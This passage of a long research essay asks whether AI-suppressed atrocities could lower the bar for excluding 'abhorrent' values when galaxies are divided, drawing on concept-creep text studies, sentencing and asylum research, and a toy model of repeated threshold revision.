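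Lyu and colleagues point out that anyone with the information to give perfect feedback would not need the judge. This is even more of a problem for ethics, because a society that agreed on every borderline case would have little need for a panel to decide them. However, feedback can move a threshold without revealing a truth. In the dot experiment, the team chose a line and enforced it, and people learned where it was. An authority could do the same for "abhorrent" by decree, provided that it kept its own line fixed.

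A court of appeal could show lower judges that they had been too strict by reversing some of their exclusions. But the appeal judges would live in the same peaceful world as everyone else, and if their thresholds had also fallen, their rulings would teach the new standard instead of the old one. The lower judges would also hear about their false alarms but hardly ever about their misses, because people who lose their share have every reason to appeal, whereas the creatures who would suffer if a sadist were admitted can't. That would encourage the judges to narrow the category, perhaps until they admitted values that they should have excluded.

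Outcomes, by contrast, reveal misses more readily than false alarms. If judges admit a party that goes on to fill a galaxy with torment, the mistake may become obvious, but nobody finds out if they exclude a party that would have done no harm, because it never gets the galaxy. Parole boards have the same difficulty, since they hear about released prisoners who commit new crimes but can't observe what the prisoners they kept inside would have done. Hearing only about misses may not be enough to make judges widen the category. In the road study, drivers who got feedback only when they missed a hazard still missed more of them when hazards were rare (25.6 per cent against 16.1), perhaps because they so seldom heard of a miss. Outcomes also can't settle whether a taste for cruel jokes is abhorrent, since they bear only on what a party would do.

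An advantage of precedent is that old decisions stay the same. A judge who looked up a century-old ruling might discover that the court had once admitted values very like the ones it was about to exclude. But someone has to choose the ruling and argue that it is similar enough, and an experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests that this choice matters a good deal. They had 290 people on a commercial platform label images of blood cells, and gave feedback on about a third of the images. Among the images without feedback, 20 per cent showed blasts for everyone. Among those with feedback, the proportion was 20 per cent for some people and 50 per cent for others. The people who saw 50 per cent missed fewer blasts in the images without feedback, but raised more false alarms there. By analogy, whoever selected the precedents that judges study could move the threshold for every other case without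 changing the wording of the criterion.

A panel would not necessarily correct a shift that its members share. In the earlier blood-cell experiment, when 10 per cent of cells were cancerous, majority votes of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than the students did individually. Voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of three independent judges has a 40 per cent chance of recognising a case, the majority recognises it 35 per cent of the time.

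An exclusion criterion would also involve two different tasks, and rarity might affect them in opposite ways. Finding out whether a party secretly wants to torment creatures is like looking for a gun in a bag. In both cases, the fact is hidden and rarely alarming, and it may eventually come to light. Deciding whether an openly stated value is abhorrent is more like deciding whether a dot is blue. The same judges could therefore overlook the few sadists who concealed their aims while excluding more and more people who were frank about milder ones. When sadists are rare, judges have good reason to doubt that any particular applicant is one, but the rarity is not evidence about whether a value the applicant openly admits to is bad enough to exclude.

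## Evidence from history, texts and courts

People in the experiments changed their judgments within an hour, whereas words such as "bullying" and "trauma" broadened over decades. If the laboratory effect explains part of that history, each harm should have declined before the concept widened, and the concepts should have widened most where the decline was greatest. They should also have widened mainly to include milder cases.

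People must also encounter fewer cases of a harm as it declines. In the experiments, people's thresholds shifted in response to the cases they saw, and most people see serious violence only in the news. If newspapers print as many murder stories in a peaceful year as in a violent one, their readers' idea of harm is unlikely to widen. A full test would therefore track how common a harm is, how often people hear about it, and how mild a case they still count as an example of it.

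### Measuring how broad a word is

Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, studied the words "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma", along with related words such as "addict". They compared 825,628 abstracts of psychology papers from 1970 to 2017 with about 250,000 general American texts, including fiction, newspapers and television.

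A program first turned each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words which appear in similar company have similar vectors. For each decade, Vylomova and Haslam picked 50 sentences containing, say, "bullying", and averaged the vectors of the nearest nine words on either side. This gave each sentence a vector of its own, which roughly represents what the sentence is about. They then compared every pair of sentences by cosine similarity:

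similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

In this formula, a and b are the two vectors, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the sentences have nothing in common. Fifty sentences make 1,225 pairs. A word counts as broad if the average across the pairs is low, because that means it appears in varied contexts. For example, the average for "bullying" is high if every sentence from one decade mentions pupils and playgrounds, and it falls if half the sentences from ten years later mention managers and emails.

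| Word | Psychology abstracts | General American texts |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Widened gradually from the 1970s | Widened slightly from the 1990s |
| Bullying | Widened from the 1990s to the 2000s, then narrowed | Little change |
| Harassment | Widened sharply from the 1980s to the 1990s, then levelled off | Widened in the 2000s |
| Prejudice | Narrowed in the 2010s | Kept widening |
| Trauma | Widened only slightly, having been broad already | Widened, though part of the change may come from combining two collections of texts |

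So the words did not all broaden together, and they changed more in psychology than in general use. *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* (Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam, 2019), an earlier analysis that built the vectors differently, found a similar pattern. It also cautioned that the method mainly detects horizontal creep and does not adequately capture a shift towards milder cases, which is an important limitation here. If teachers began to call an unkind remark "bullying" as well as a beating, the sentences would still be about pupils, schools and victims, so the average similarity would hardly change.

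The breadth scores therefore provide little information about the kind of widening that falling prevalence should cause. The vectors from the psychology abstracts do contain one hint of it, because "prejudice" moved closer to "microinsult" and "microassault", although its overall breadth did not grow. These terms describe slights that an earlier generation of researchers would probably not have studied as prejudice.

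### Whether words have come to cover milder harms

Other studies measure how severe the words around a term are. For each use of a term such as "trauma", researchers take the five words on each side, look up published ratings of how unpleasant and emotionally intense those words are, and average the scores. A use of "depression" near "suicidal" scores higher than one near "slight".

*The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, by Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, applied this method to the psychology abstracts and found that "trauma" had come to appear in less severe contexts since 1970, as vertical creep predicts. A later team expected the same for "anxiety" and "depression" but found that both words had come to appear in more severe contexts over time, in both academic abstracts and general American texts.

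Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, tried to find out why. They analysed the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million New York Times articles from 1970 to 2023. The severity score rose for "depression", but "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant trend. Even for "depression", the year of publication explains only about half of one per cent of the variation between uses. The rise shrank and lost significance when they controlled for how closely each article's language resembled writing about mental health. Newspapers once used "depression" more often for weather systems and economic slumps. They now use it more for an illness, which people discuss in darker language, so the rise reflects a change in subject rather than a change in the threshold for applying the word.

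When the team pooled the names of particular disorders, such as "anorexia", the names appeared in slightly milder contexts over time. But of the 19 names common enough to examine separately, 18 showed no trend and one appeared in more severe contexts. The pooled average severity can fall if newspapers write more about the milder disorders, even if no one applies any of the names to milder cases.

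A deeper problem with using severity scores to measure thresholds is that they reflect the tone of a passage, not the seriousness of the event. Someone who calls a cancelled holiday "traumatic" may well add that it was horrible and devastating, and that sentence would score as severe. If mild events have come to seem worse, which is one reading of the laboratory results, the threshold could fall a long way while the score stayed flat. To detect this, researchers would have to record what happened to the person as well as the adjectives used to describe it.

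### Words and actual rates of harm

These text studies do not compare their results with rates of violence, bullying or abuse, so Haslam's suggestion that declining violence helped to widen the concepts remains an interpretation. A few rough comparisons are possible, but they do not support it.

"Addiction" widened more steadily than any of the other four words in the psychology abstracts, as researchers extended it to gaming and the internet. But drug addiction was hardly becoming rare, since American deaths from drug overdoses roughly quadrupled between 1999 and 2017. Bigotry seems to fit better the idea that concepts widen as serious harms become rare, though only partly. Haslam and colleagues describe how "racism" came to include subtler attitudes as violent bigotry declined, but the measured breadth of "prejudice" in psychology did not grow, and only the word's move towards "microinsult"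 supports the idea.

The timing also fits poorly with falling violence as the main cause. Violent crime in the United States peaked in the early 1990s and then fell for years, so the words should have changed faster in that later period. Instead, all five changed most between the 1980s and the 1990s, and less after that. This comparison is crude because violent crime is different from bullying or harassment, and some of the words were so rare in the 1980s that their vectors for that decade are unreliable.

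A better test would not be hard to design. McGrath and Haslam already have a set of 40 short stories and ask people whether each is an example of bullying, prejudice, trauma or mental disorder. Researchers could show the same stories to new samples of people every few years, in countries where school bullying had fallen at different speeds.

### Other reasons for a concept to widen

If a concept widened after a harm declined, the laboratory effect would be only one possible cause. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine brought polio under control, the charity turned to birth defects. It needed a new purpose for its staff, donors and reputation, and it could make this change without anyone coming to see birth defects as a kind of polio.

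Concepts also widen when people learn that something does more damage than they thought. In 1991 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention treated 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood as the level of concern. Later research found harm at lower levels and identified no safe level. In 2012 the agency switched to a reference value set at the 97.5th percentile of young children's levels, which came to 5 micrograms, and in 2021 it lowered the value to 3.5 because children's levels had fallen. A threshold set this way always has about one child in forty above it at the time it is set. So new knowledge explains why officials care about small amounts of lead, but the threshold now falls by rule as lead becomes rarer. The agency openly and deliberately made its threshold depend on rank, as range-frequency theory says people's judgments do without their awareness.

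Advocates and professions have their own motives for widening concepts of harm. Haslam and colleagues note that one can trace the expansion of psychiatric diagnosis to professional bodies, lobby groups and industry. A wider diagnosis can bring clinicians more patients and drug companies more customers, and it can help people who are suffering get recognition and treatment. If these motives matter, concepts should widen most among professionals. Concepts did change more in psychology abstracts than in general texts, but this is equally consistent with ideas starting in universities and spreading slowly.

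These pressures have not loosened every definition, however. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric handbook. The criteria did not generally loosen between 1980 and 2013, though those for autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and some eating and substance use disorders did expand. But these studies tested the wording of the criteria, and clinicians could still apply the same wording more generously.

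Growing moral concern about harm may be the most serious rival explanation. In the Google Books collection, the use of words about harm as a moral matter rose steeply from about 1980, while the use of words for the other four kinds of moral concern in the same analysis did not. A general rise in concern about harm would widen concepts of harm whether or not each particular harm had become rare, which would help to explain the case of "addiction".

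McGrath and Haslam found that someone with a broad concept of bullying also tends to have broad concepts of prejudice, trauma and mental disorder (correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.47). Such people also tend to be more politically liberal and more morally concerned about harm. People in the same country at the same time encounter roughly similar amounts of serious harm, so prevalence is unlikely to explain much of the difference between them. It could still explain change over time, just as better food and health were the main reason people grew taller over the twentieth century, even though genes account for most of the variation in height within a rich country.

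Data on age test one version of the prevalence account more directly. If people compare each case with everything they remember, those who lived through more violent decades should have narrower concepts of harm. Haslam and colleagues expected age to be related to the breadth of people's concepts, but they report that it was not. However, participants in two of the main studies averaged about 36 years old, so this is weak evidence about people in their seventies.

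### Crimes judged after other crimes

Courts are in some ways better than texts for detecting a moving threshold, because judges give sentences as numbers and see thousands of comparable cases. Psychologists began by testing students. Parducci, who proposed range-frequency theory, gave two groups of them lists of 18 wrongful acts to rate. Six acts were on both lists. The other twelve were fairly mild on one list, such as cheating at solitaire, and nasty on the other, such as using guns on striking workers. Although he told the students to rate each act as if it were the only one, those with the nasty list rated the six shared acts more leniently.

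Pepitone and DiNubile (1976) reported a similar contrast effect for crimes, in which an offence seemed milder after a graver one. In *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, Rodríguez and Blanco (2016) had 152 Spanish students sentence five offenders each. Half first sentenced four grave crimes, including a negligent homicide, and half sentenced four lesser ones, including threats and a road-safety offence. Everyone then sentenced the same violent robber to between 12 and 36 months.

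Students who had just dealt with grave crimes chose 12 or 16 months more often, while those who had dealt with lesser crimes more often chose 32 or 36. The difference was highly significant (χ² = 20.31 with 6 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), with a Cramér's V of about 0.37 on a scale from 0 (the earlier cases made no difference) to 1 (they completely determined the sentence). The result is more impressive because the students with grave crimes had just been choosing among much longer sentences, up to 60 months. Staying close to those numbers, which psychologists call anchoring, would have led them to punish the robber more.

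### Judges with milder caseloads

*Relative Judgments* (Leibovitch, 2016) tested whether real judges, who have training, guidelines and experience, also respond to the mix of cases they see. Courts in Pennsylvania assign cases at random. Over many years, judges in the same court therefore get similar caseloads, but a new judge may start with mostly minor offences while a colleague starts with serious ones. Leibovitch paired newly elected judges who had started in the same district and year but whose first cases differed in severity, and compared the sentences they gave after their caseloads had evened out, which took about three months.

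*Punishing on a Curve* (Leibovitch, 2017) reports that judges who had started with milder cases imposed sentences about two months longer, an increase of 25 per cent on an average of eight months. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to choose a sentence in or above the guidelines' range for aggravated offences. The gap took about six months to disappear.

This is the best evidence from outside the laboratory that a mild caseload makes trained, accountable people harsher. The effect lasted for months, far longer than Wilson's equation would predict if only the last few cases mattered. But it faded as the judges saw more cases, so their standards did not change permanently. These judges were also new, and someone with twenty years of serious cases to remember might respond much less to a few months of mild ones.

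Most differences in caseload between courts are permanent. Leibovitch points out that juvenile courts have often punished more harshly than adult courts, that judges in small towns tend to be harsher than those in big cities, and that courts which hear only minor offences sometimes give heavier sentences than higher courts give for similar conduct. We would expect these patterns if judges assessed the severity of each case relative to the others they hear. But the patterns could also arise because rural voters prefer strict judges, or because officials choose judges for specialised courts based on their views, so they are weaker evidence than the random assignments.

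Comparisons can also go wrong when a case passes between institutions that compare different things. In the 1960s, according to Leibovitch, Californian judges compared marijuana offences with other crimes and thought the prison terms they had to impose were extremely harsh. They recommended releasing offenders after the minimum, usually six to twelve months. The parole board compared time served, and most of its cases were prisoners who served at least thirty months. Even eighteen months looked too short to the board, so it kept the marijuana offenders in prison longer than the judges had recommended.

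A medical study from 1934 involved a repeating process that the 2018 experiments never tested. Doctors examined 389 children to see who needed their tonsils out. The children whom one doctor cleared were sent to a second, and those cleared again were sent to a third. Each doctor recommended surgery for about half of the children he saw, so by the end fewer than a fifth of the children had not been recommended for it. The doctors may have expected about half of any group to need the operation. But if their diagnoses were little better than chance, the same thing would have happened without any comparison between children. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about any procedure that judges people again after clearing them.

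Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, analysed 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago. In the ten days after sentencing a first-degree murderer, judges gave other defendants sentences that were 97 days (13 per cent) longer on average, whereas a contrast effect would have made them shorter. The increase was about twice as large for defendants of the same race as the murderer and for those who faced more serious charges, which suggests that the judges were still thinking of the murder.

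The two findings can both be true, because Leibovitch measured the effect of a whole caseload over months, while Srinivasan measured the effect of one extreme case in the days after the judge had handed down a sentence of twenty years or more. But Leibovitch's evidence implies that in a world without atrocities, judges who stopped seeing murders would become harsher towards lesser offenders, whereas Srinivasan's implies that they would no longer have extreme cases making them harsher. Contrast effects in court are real, but a few appalling cases will not reliably make judges lenient about everything else.

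### Asylum decisions in sequence

Judges' decisions can also depend on the order of cases without any change in their standards. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied American asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous request than if they had denied it. The estimated difference was 5.5 points after two grants in a row.

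The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak is due to end. Suppose a judge imagines that cases are drawn from a pool of three strong claims and three weak ones. After one strong claim, only two of the remaining five are strong, so the judge thinks the next has a 40 per cent chance of being strong instead of 50, and looks at it more sceptically. Real cases don't come from a small pool that runs out, so each applicant's chances should be the same whatever happened to the person before.

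Chen and colleagues use the formula 2βa(1 − a) to estimate the share of decisions that the bias reverses. Here β is the drop in the chance of a grant after a previous grant, and a is the share of requests that the judge usually grants. With β = 0.033 and a = 0.5, the result is about 1.7 per cent, which is a small share but includes applicants who are sent home because of the bias.

A judge who leans towards "no" after a "yes" also leans towards "yes" after a "no", so the errors largely cancel and the overall grant rate stays about the same. A lasting fall in the threshold, by contrast, pushes all the errors in one direction. The gambler's fallacy could produce a lasting shift only in a judge with an outdated idea of how common abhorrent cases are. A judge who still believed that a third of all cases were abhorrent might feel, after a long run of mild ones, that an abhorrent one was overdue,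 and so call a borderline case abhorrent. But that judge should stop doing so after learning the new proportion, whereas the warning in Study 2 did not stop students from widening "blue".

Contrast could also explain part of the asylum result, since an ordinary applicant might look weak after a very strong one. If so, judges should be toughest after granting asylum to an especially deserving applicant. An early version of the study found no sign of this, though contrast remains possible according to the 2016 version. Incentives also affected the loan officers, who reversed up to 9 per cent of their decisions when their pay was flat and considerably fewer when it depended on being right.

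### When common misconduct comes to seem normal

Concepts of wrongdoing can shrink as well. In his 1993 essay *Defining Deviancy Down*, the sociologist and US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that Americans had responded to rising crime and family breakdown by ceasing to treat much of it as abnormal. One of his examples was the St Valentine's Day massacre of 1929, in which gangsters murdered seven men in Chicago. The massacre shocked the country and was included in encyclopedias. By the 1990s, he observed, killings on that scale had become almost routine in some cities and caused far less alarm.

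Moynihan's argument describes the same relation as prevalence-induced concept change, but for serious offences becoming more common rather than rarer. In Study 5, participants' concept of blue narrowed as blue dots became common. If crime works the same way, people should overlook lesser offences when serious ones are common and start to notice them again when serious ones become rare.

Research on police and prosecutors offers some support. Leibovitch cites studies in which officers in high-crime districts regarded prostitution and drug offences as tolerable, while officers in quieter districts pursued them vigilantly. Junior prosecutors tend to insist on the most serious charge, and many say in interviews that they became more lenient as they moved on to worse crimes. Experience and promotion change prosecutors in other ways too, so the interviews can't show that exposure to worse crimes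 alone is responsible.

People's beliefs about prevalence may matter more than prevalence itself. Aldrovandi, Wood and Brown (2013), in *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, asked people about their own illegal downloading of software. How much someone downloaded did not predict how serious they thought it was, but where they believed they ranked among other people did. On average, they believed that 84 per cent of others downloaded more than they did. Most of them must have been wrong, since the average person can't be near the bottom. A society could come to accept a kind of misconduct because people overestimate how common it is.

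Moynihan proposed a different mechanism, which he took from the sociologist Kai Erikson. Communities have only so many police officers, courtrooms and prison cells, so they can deal with only a certain amount of deviance. When crime rises beyond that, they stop counting the lesser offences, and when it falls, they have capacity to spare. This can happen without anyone's perception of any offence changing. An officer with no murders to investigate has time to make arrests for loitering, just as Gilbert's emergency doctor has time to treat a broken arm on a quiet Sunday. Researchers can't use arrest figures to distinguish this from a lower threshold, because both produce more arrests for loitering. They would have to ask the officers how serious they think loitering is, both before and after the murders stopped.

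## Would suppressing atrocities lower the bar for exclusion?

A town whose police start arresting loiterers when murders stop can reverse that policy the following year. People dividing up the galaxies may not get a second chance, so it matters more whether they would also widen their idea of an abhorrent value as atrocities became rare.

Published proposals for the long-term future raise the question of exclusion but don't settle it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) asks whether the owners of star systems should be free to create beings that suffer egregiously, but doesn't answer. In its essay on moral trade, Forethought recommends trying hard to stop people from carrying out threats that destroy value, even if that requires sacrifices, but isn't sure that rival groups would all accept a legal system that reliably stopped them. Both ideas concern what owners may do with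 their shares rather than who should have a share.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to naming values that someone might want to exclude. It defines fanatics as people who are certain they possess the truth, hate an enemy group and are willing to use any means. Its authors think that fanatics who permanently controlled even 1 per cent of the accessible universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. But they oppose trying to disempower fanatics completely whatever the risk, because the attempt could itself start a conflict.

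The closest thing to a worry about widening appears in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The essay is about lock-in, which happens when a few outcomes become very likely and most others become nearly impossible. It raises the possibility that the whole world might commit to some minimal moral norms, which would lead to a much more thorough lock-in. It attributes this to power building on itself, not to serious harms becoming rare. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

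Rarity is the main factor in the argument below. The argument is a reconstruction that combines the laboratory findings with Forethought's account of lock-in, and it does not appear in Forethought's essays on moral trade and lock-in.

1. Advanced AI makes grave atrocities rare.
2. The people who apply the exclusion criterion therefore encounter few grave cases.
3. They judge each case by comparing it with others, and nobody tells them when they are wrong.
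4. Their judgments change the rule, or what the rule means in practice.
5. A wider rule is harder to narrow than it was to widen.
6. The widening is a mistake.

If the first five premises are true, the bar for exclusion falls and stays low. Someone could still welcome that, so the argument also needs the sixth. None of the six is absurd, but they may be unlikely to all be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones, should give all six together only about a 26 per cent chance. That would still be worth worrying about, because galaxies are at stake.

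### How rare atrocities would have to become

Almost everyone would like fewer atrocities, whatever else they want. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) lists very low catastrophic risk among the things that would benefit a society whatever future it was aiming for. If advanced AI gives people much more power to get what they want, it is reasonable to expect considerably fewer atrocities.

However, the people who commit atrocities may get more power too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but can do so much damage to an attacker that nobody intervenes in its prison camps. Star systems might be even easier to defend than countries with nuclear weapons. A regime that held one could torment its subjects for as long as it liked, and its neighbours might decide that they would lose too much by stopping it. Atrocities would then continue, although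 most people might live very far from them.

Preventing only the worst atrocities would also reduce prevalence only slightly. The essay counts 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each, and 266 million deaths in total. Preventing just the ten worst would have saved 181 million people, or 68 per cent of the victims, but 106 episodes would have remained, with an average of about 800,000 deaths each. Prevalence depends on the number of grave cases, which would have fallen by less than a tenth. For judges to see a substantial drop in prevalence, AI would have to prevent mass killing in general.

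The mix of harms could also change in the opposite direction. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen enormously since 1800, and the essay predicts that technology will keep removing natural and accidental harms until deliberate harm is the main kind left. A judge who compared cruelty with every other source of suffering might then see cruelty make up a growing share of a shrinking total. That judge would have less reason to widen the category of cruelty than one who compared cruel acts only with one another.

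### What the judges would see

Even if atrocities stopped tomorrow, people would still have the films, court records and memoirs. Someone who watches crime dramas sees more murders in a month than most people witness in their lives, and a judge in a peaceful century could read about a different massacre from the list of 116 every week for two years. If people also compare new cases with ones they have only read about, as Levari's work on descriptions of trauma suggests, they could still have many atrocities to compare against when few occur.

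But the judge might treat those massacres as a separate category. People often think of the distant past as having its own standards, and a judge who did so could know a great deal about Stalin and still compare each applicant only with the neighbours. Fiction might be even easier to set aside. No experiment has tested whether knowing about centuries-old atrocities keeps a present-day threshold high, so the archive is a good reason to doubt the argument but doesn't refute it.

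A more serious difficulty is that an exclusion criterion is about values, and preventing people from committing atrocities need not change their values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. These same respondents chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it.

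None of these people can build a hell, so even an excellent police force could watch them all their lives and never record an atrocity. But if applicants are judged by what they would do with a galaxy, these people are among the gravest possible cases, and they might remain 11 to 14 per cent of applicants however peaceful the world became. A judge who kept seeing that share of grave cases would be in the same position as the students in the stable groups of the 2018 study, whose thresholds did not move.

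Endorsing eternal torment in a survey has no consequences, and many of these respondents might hesitate if they could actually inflict it. Still, the figure shows how much people's desires can differ from their actions. If cases are judged by people's values, there may be far more grave ones than crime statistics suggest.

Two things could still reduce the number of grave cases that judges recognise. Judges learn about people's values largely from what people do, so cruel wishes would be hard to see if nobody could act cruelly. An applicant who expected to lose a galaxy for wanting a hell would also presumably keep quiet about it. The judges' caseload would then look mild, even though the grave cases were still there.

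Values can also follow conduct over time. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which the American government pressed hard to give up polygamy. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. If future people can choose the preferences of the beings they create, as Forethought expects, the same change might take a single generation. The second premise is therefore doubtful for the first few decades after atrocities stop and more plausible for later centuries.

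### Comparison without correction

Like the Harvard students, people judging which values are abhorrent would have no answer key. The laboratory evidence that people in this position judge by comparison is fairly good for colours but thin for morals, and the wording of the criterion would matter. The phrase "suffer egregiously" leaves room for comparison, because "egregious" comes from a Latin word for something that stands out from the flock. If other experiences are gentle enough, even quite mild suffering stands out. A criterion that named particular acts, such as creating a being in order to torture it, would leave less room for comparison, though somebody would still have to decide what counted as torture.

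The bar for exclusion can also move for reasons unrelated to rarity. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that there are between 500 million and 1 billion fanatics, roughly 6 to 12 per cent of humanity. It treats support for ideological violence as the best sign of fanaticism, but part of its evidence about American Christians is a survey in which a fifth of adults agreed that God has called Christians to dominion over American society. A person can hold that opinion about who should govern without wishing to hurt anybody.

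The authors call their numbers rough and say that the total depends heavily on where one draws the line. They did not make the estimate to decide who should receive galaxies. If a later court used it to decide whom to exclude, it could shut out millions of people for an opinion milder than the one it meant to target. A shortage of grave cases can't explain where the authors drew the line, because there were plenty of real atrocities at the time. They probably based it on the survey questions they could find.

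A category can also expand while its threshold for severity stays the same. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reader asks for the same scrutiny of confident liberal and technocratic worldviews, and points to the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965–66 with encouragement from Western powers. Such scrutiny would bring more worldviews under suspicion without lowering the threshold, because those killings are as grave as many that the essay lists. A criterion might come to exclude many more people in this way, and an observer who only counted exclusions could mistake that for prevalence-induced concept change.

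### From a judgment to a rule

Suppose that judges' thresholds do fall. The fall affects the division of the cosmos only if someone applies the criterion after it has happened.

Suppressing atrocities might not lower the bar for exclusion if people decide whom to exclude before atrocities become rare. Forethought calculates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy within reach. There may be only a few years between governments realising that this is coming and it happening. If they divide up the star systems then, the people who decide will have grown up with wars and massacres in the news, and they will apply the criterion only once. Their great-grandchildren might come to find almost everything abhorrent, but that would not change who owned the star systems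 unless they could take back the shares.

So the argument has little force against a rule that decides who gets a share at the outset, but more against a rule about what owners may do with their shares, which must be enforced for as long as there are owners. A ban on creating beings that suffer egregiously would produce new cases every year, and so would a requirement to vet heirs, newly designed beings or the terms of each moral trade. Limits on use are gentler than exclusion, but replacing exclusion with them is unlikely to avoid the problem, because they give the threshold many more occasions to move.

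A machine could keep the rule's meaning from changing. Forethought describes how a world government might align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across all kinds of mental work, to enforce a constitution. The government would store copies of the original system and could reload it to check whether later versions, which had learned and changed, still followed the constitution as first intended. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution. The original would have had no reason to lower its threshold, because it would not have been exposed to three centuries of mild cases.

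This would work only as far as the constitution settled the question. If it required excluding whatever the current public found abhorrent, and the public had come to abhor rudeness, the original system would correctly classify rude people as excluded. Drafters who were unsure of their own morals might well write such a clause to leave room for progress.

Where people rather than machines apply a rule, an institution can start acting differently because people use one word differently, even if no one rewrites the rule. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, explains how. Conceptual inflation, in Kitsik's sense, happens when people become more willing to use a term such as "sexual harassment" to point out a problem, and more willing to accept it when others do. Such terms direct a community's attention partly through emotion, since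 people notice alarming words, and partly through commitment. A university rector may feel nothing on hearing "sexual harassment", but the university has publicly promised to act against it, so the rector must deal with whatever is now called that. Similarly, once psychologists began to call compulsive gambling an addiction, researchers committed to studying addiction had a reason to study gambling.

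Kitsik examines the effects of inflation, takes no side on its causes, and says explicitly that the account doesn't compete with falling prevalence as an explanation. The two can therefore be combined. Falling prevalence makes people more willing to call things "abhorrent", and a court that has sworn to exclude abhorrent values must then exclude more of them, even if nobody votes for a harsher rule.

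This process may slow as the definition of a harm widens, because people may take that harm less seriously. Kitsik cites experiments by Dakin, McGrath, Rhee and Haslam in which people who had seen marginal examples of a harm took that kind of harm less seriously than people who had seen typical ones. If "abhorrent" came to cover rude remarks, the word might lose force, and people might stop thinking that anyone should forfeit a galaxy for abhorrent behavior. But a written penalty stays the same even if the word loses force. Kitsik expects institutional commitments to be steadier than feelings, which is reassuring if universities are to keep dealing with harassment but worrying if a tribunal could apply the penalty to rudeness.

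### A toy model of repeated lowering

The toy model below shows what would determine how far the bar fell if it dropped repeatedly. The numbers are invented and are not predictions about real courts.

Suppose the severity of parties' values is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the court first excludes every party above 50. At each revision, it moves the threshold to the midpoint of the remaining range and excludes every party above it. The first revision lowers the threshold to 25 and the second to 12.5. After five revisions, the threshold is below 2, and the court is excluding parties it would once have considered nearly blameless.

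Now suppose that the court gives some weight to its original standard. Call that weight *a*, where *a* = 1 means that only the original standard counts and *a* = 0 means that only the remaining cases do:

next threshold = *a* × 50 + (1 − *a*) × (current threshold ÷ 2)

With *a* = 0.5, the threshold goes from 50 to 37.5, then to 34.4, and settles near 33. For any weight *a*, it settles where the next threshold equals the current one, which is at 100*a* ÷ (1 + *a*). A weight of 0.1 leads to about 9, a weight of 0.25 to 20, and a weight of 0.9 to about 47. The same psychology can therefore lower the threshold a lot or very little, depending on the weight, which nobody has measured for any institution.

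Adding weight to the original standard raises the final threshold most when that weight is small. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.1 lifts the threshold by 9 points, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lifts it by less than 3. With half the weight on the original standard, three quarters of the total drop happens at the first revision, so even a court that revised its threshold only once would lower it most of the way.

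The court's choice of standard matters even more. Courts usually follow their most recent decisions rather than their founding ones. Suppose the court gives half the weight to the threshold inherited from the previous revision instead of to the original 50.

| Revision | No weight on any earlier standard | Half the weight on the original 50 | Half the weight on the previous threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
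| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 34.4 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 33.6 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 33.4 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 11.9 |
| In the long run | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

The two courts that respect tradition set the same threshold at the first revision and diverge after that. The court that follows its latest decision starts from a slightly lower threshold each time, so its threshold keeps falling unless it gives that decision a weight of 1. With nine tenths of the weight on the previous threshold, the bar still falls by 5 per cent at every revision. Each generation of judges could truthfully say that it had barely changed the standard it was given, but the bar drops below 25 at the fourteenth revision.

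The model assumes that judges stop comparing the remaining parties with those already excluded. If they kept the excluded parties in mind, the cases would still run from 0 to 100, the midpoint would stay at 50, and the standard would not change. The model also assumes that the judges are not among the judged. If they give no weight to earlier standards, every revision excludes half of the remaining parties. Those parties would surely notice, and they have votes, lawyers and a strong interest in the outcome. A court that gives half the weight to the original 50 excludes only a quarter of the remaining parties at the first revision and about a twelfth at the second, which a majority could impose more easily. So a slow decline is politically more plausible than a collapse, unless a small group with very mild values holds all the power.

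### Why a wider rule might stay wide

The psychology does not make a lower threshold permanent. The Pennsylvania judges' extra harshness disappeared within months, and if atrocities came back, people would probably remember what the criterion was for. Any reason to expect a wider rule to last has to come from outside the psychology.

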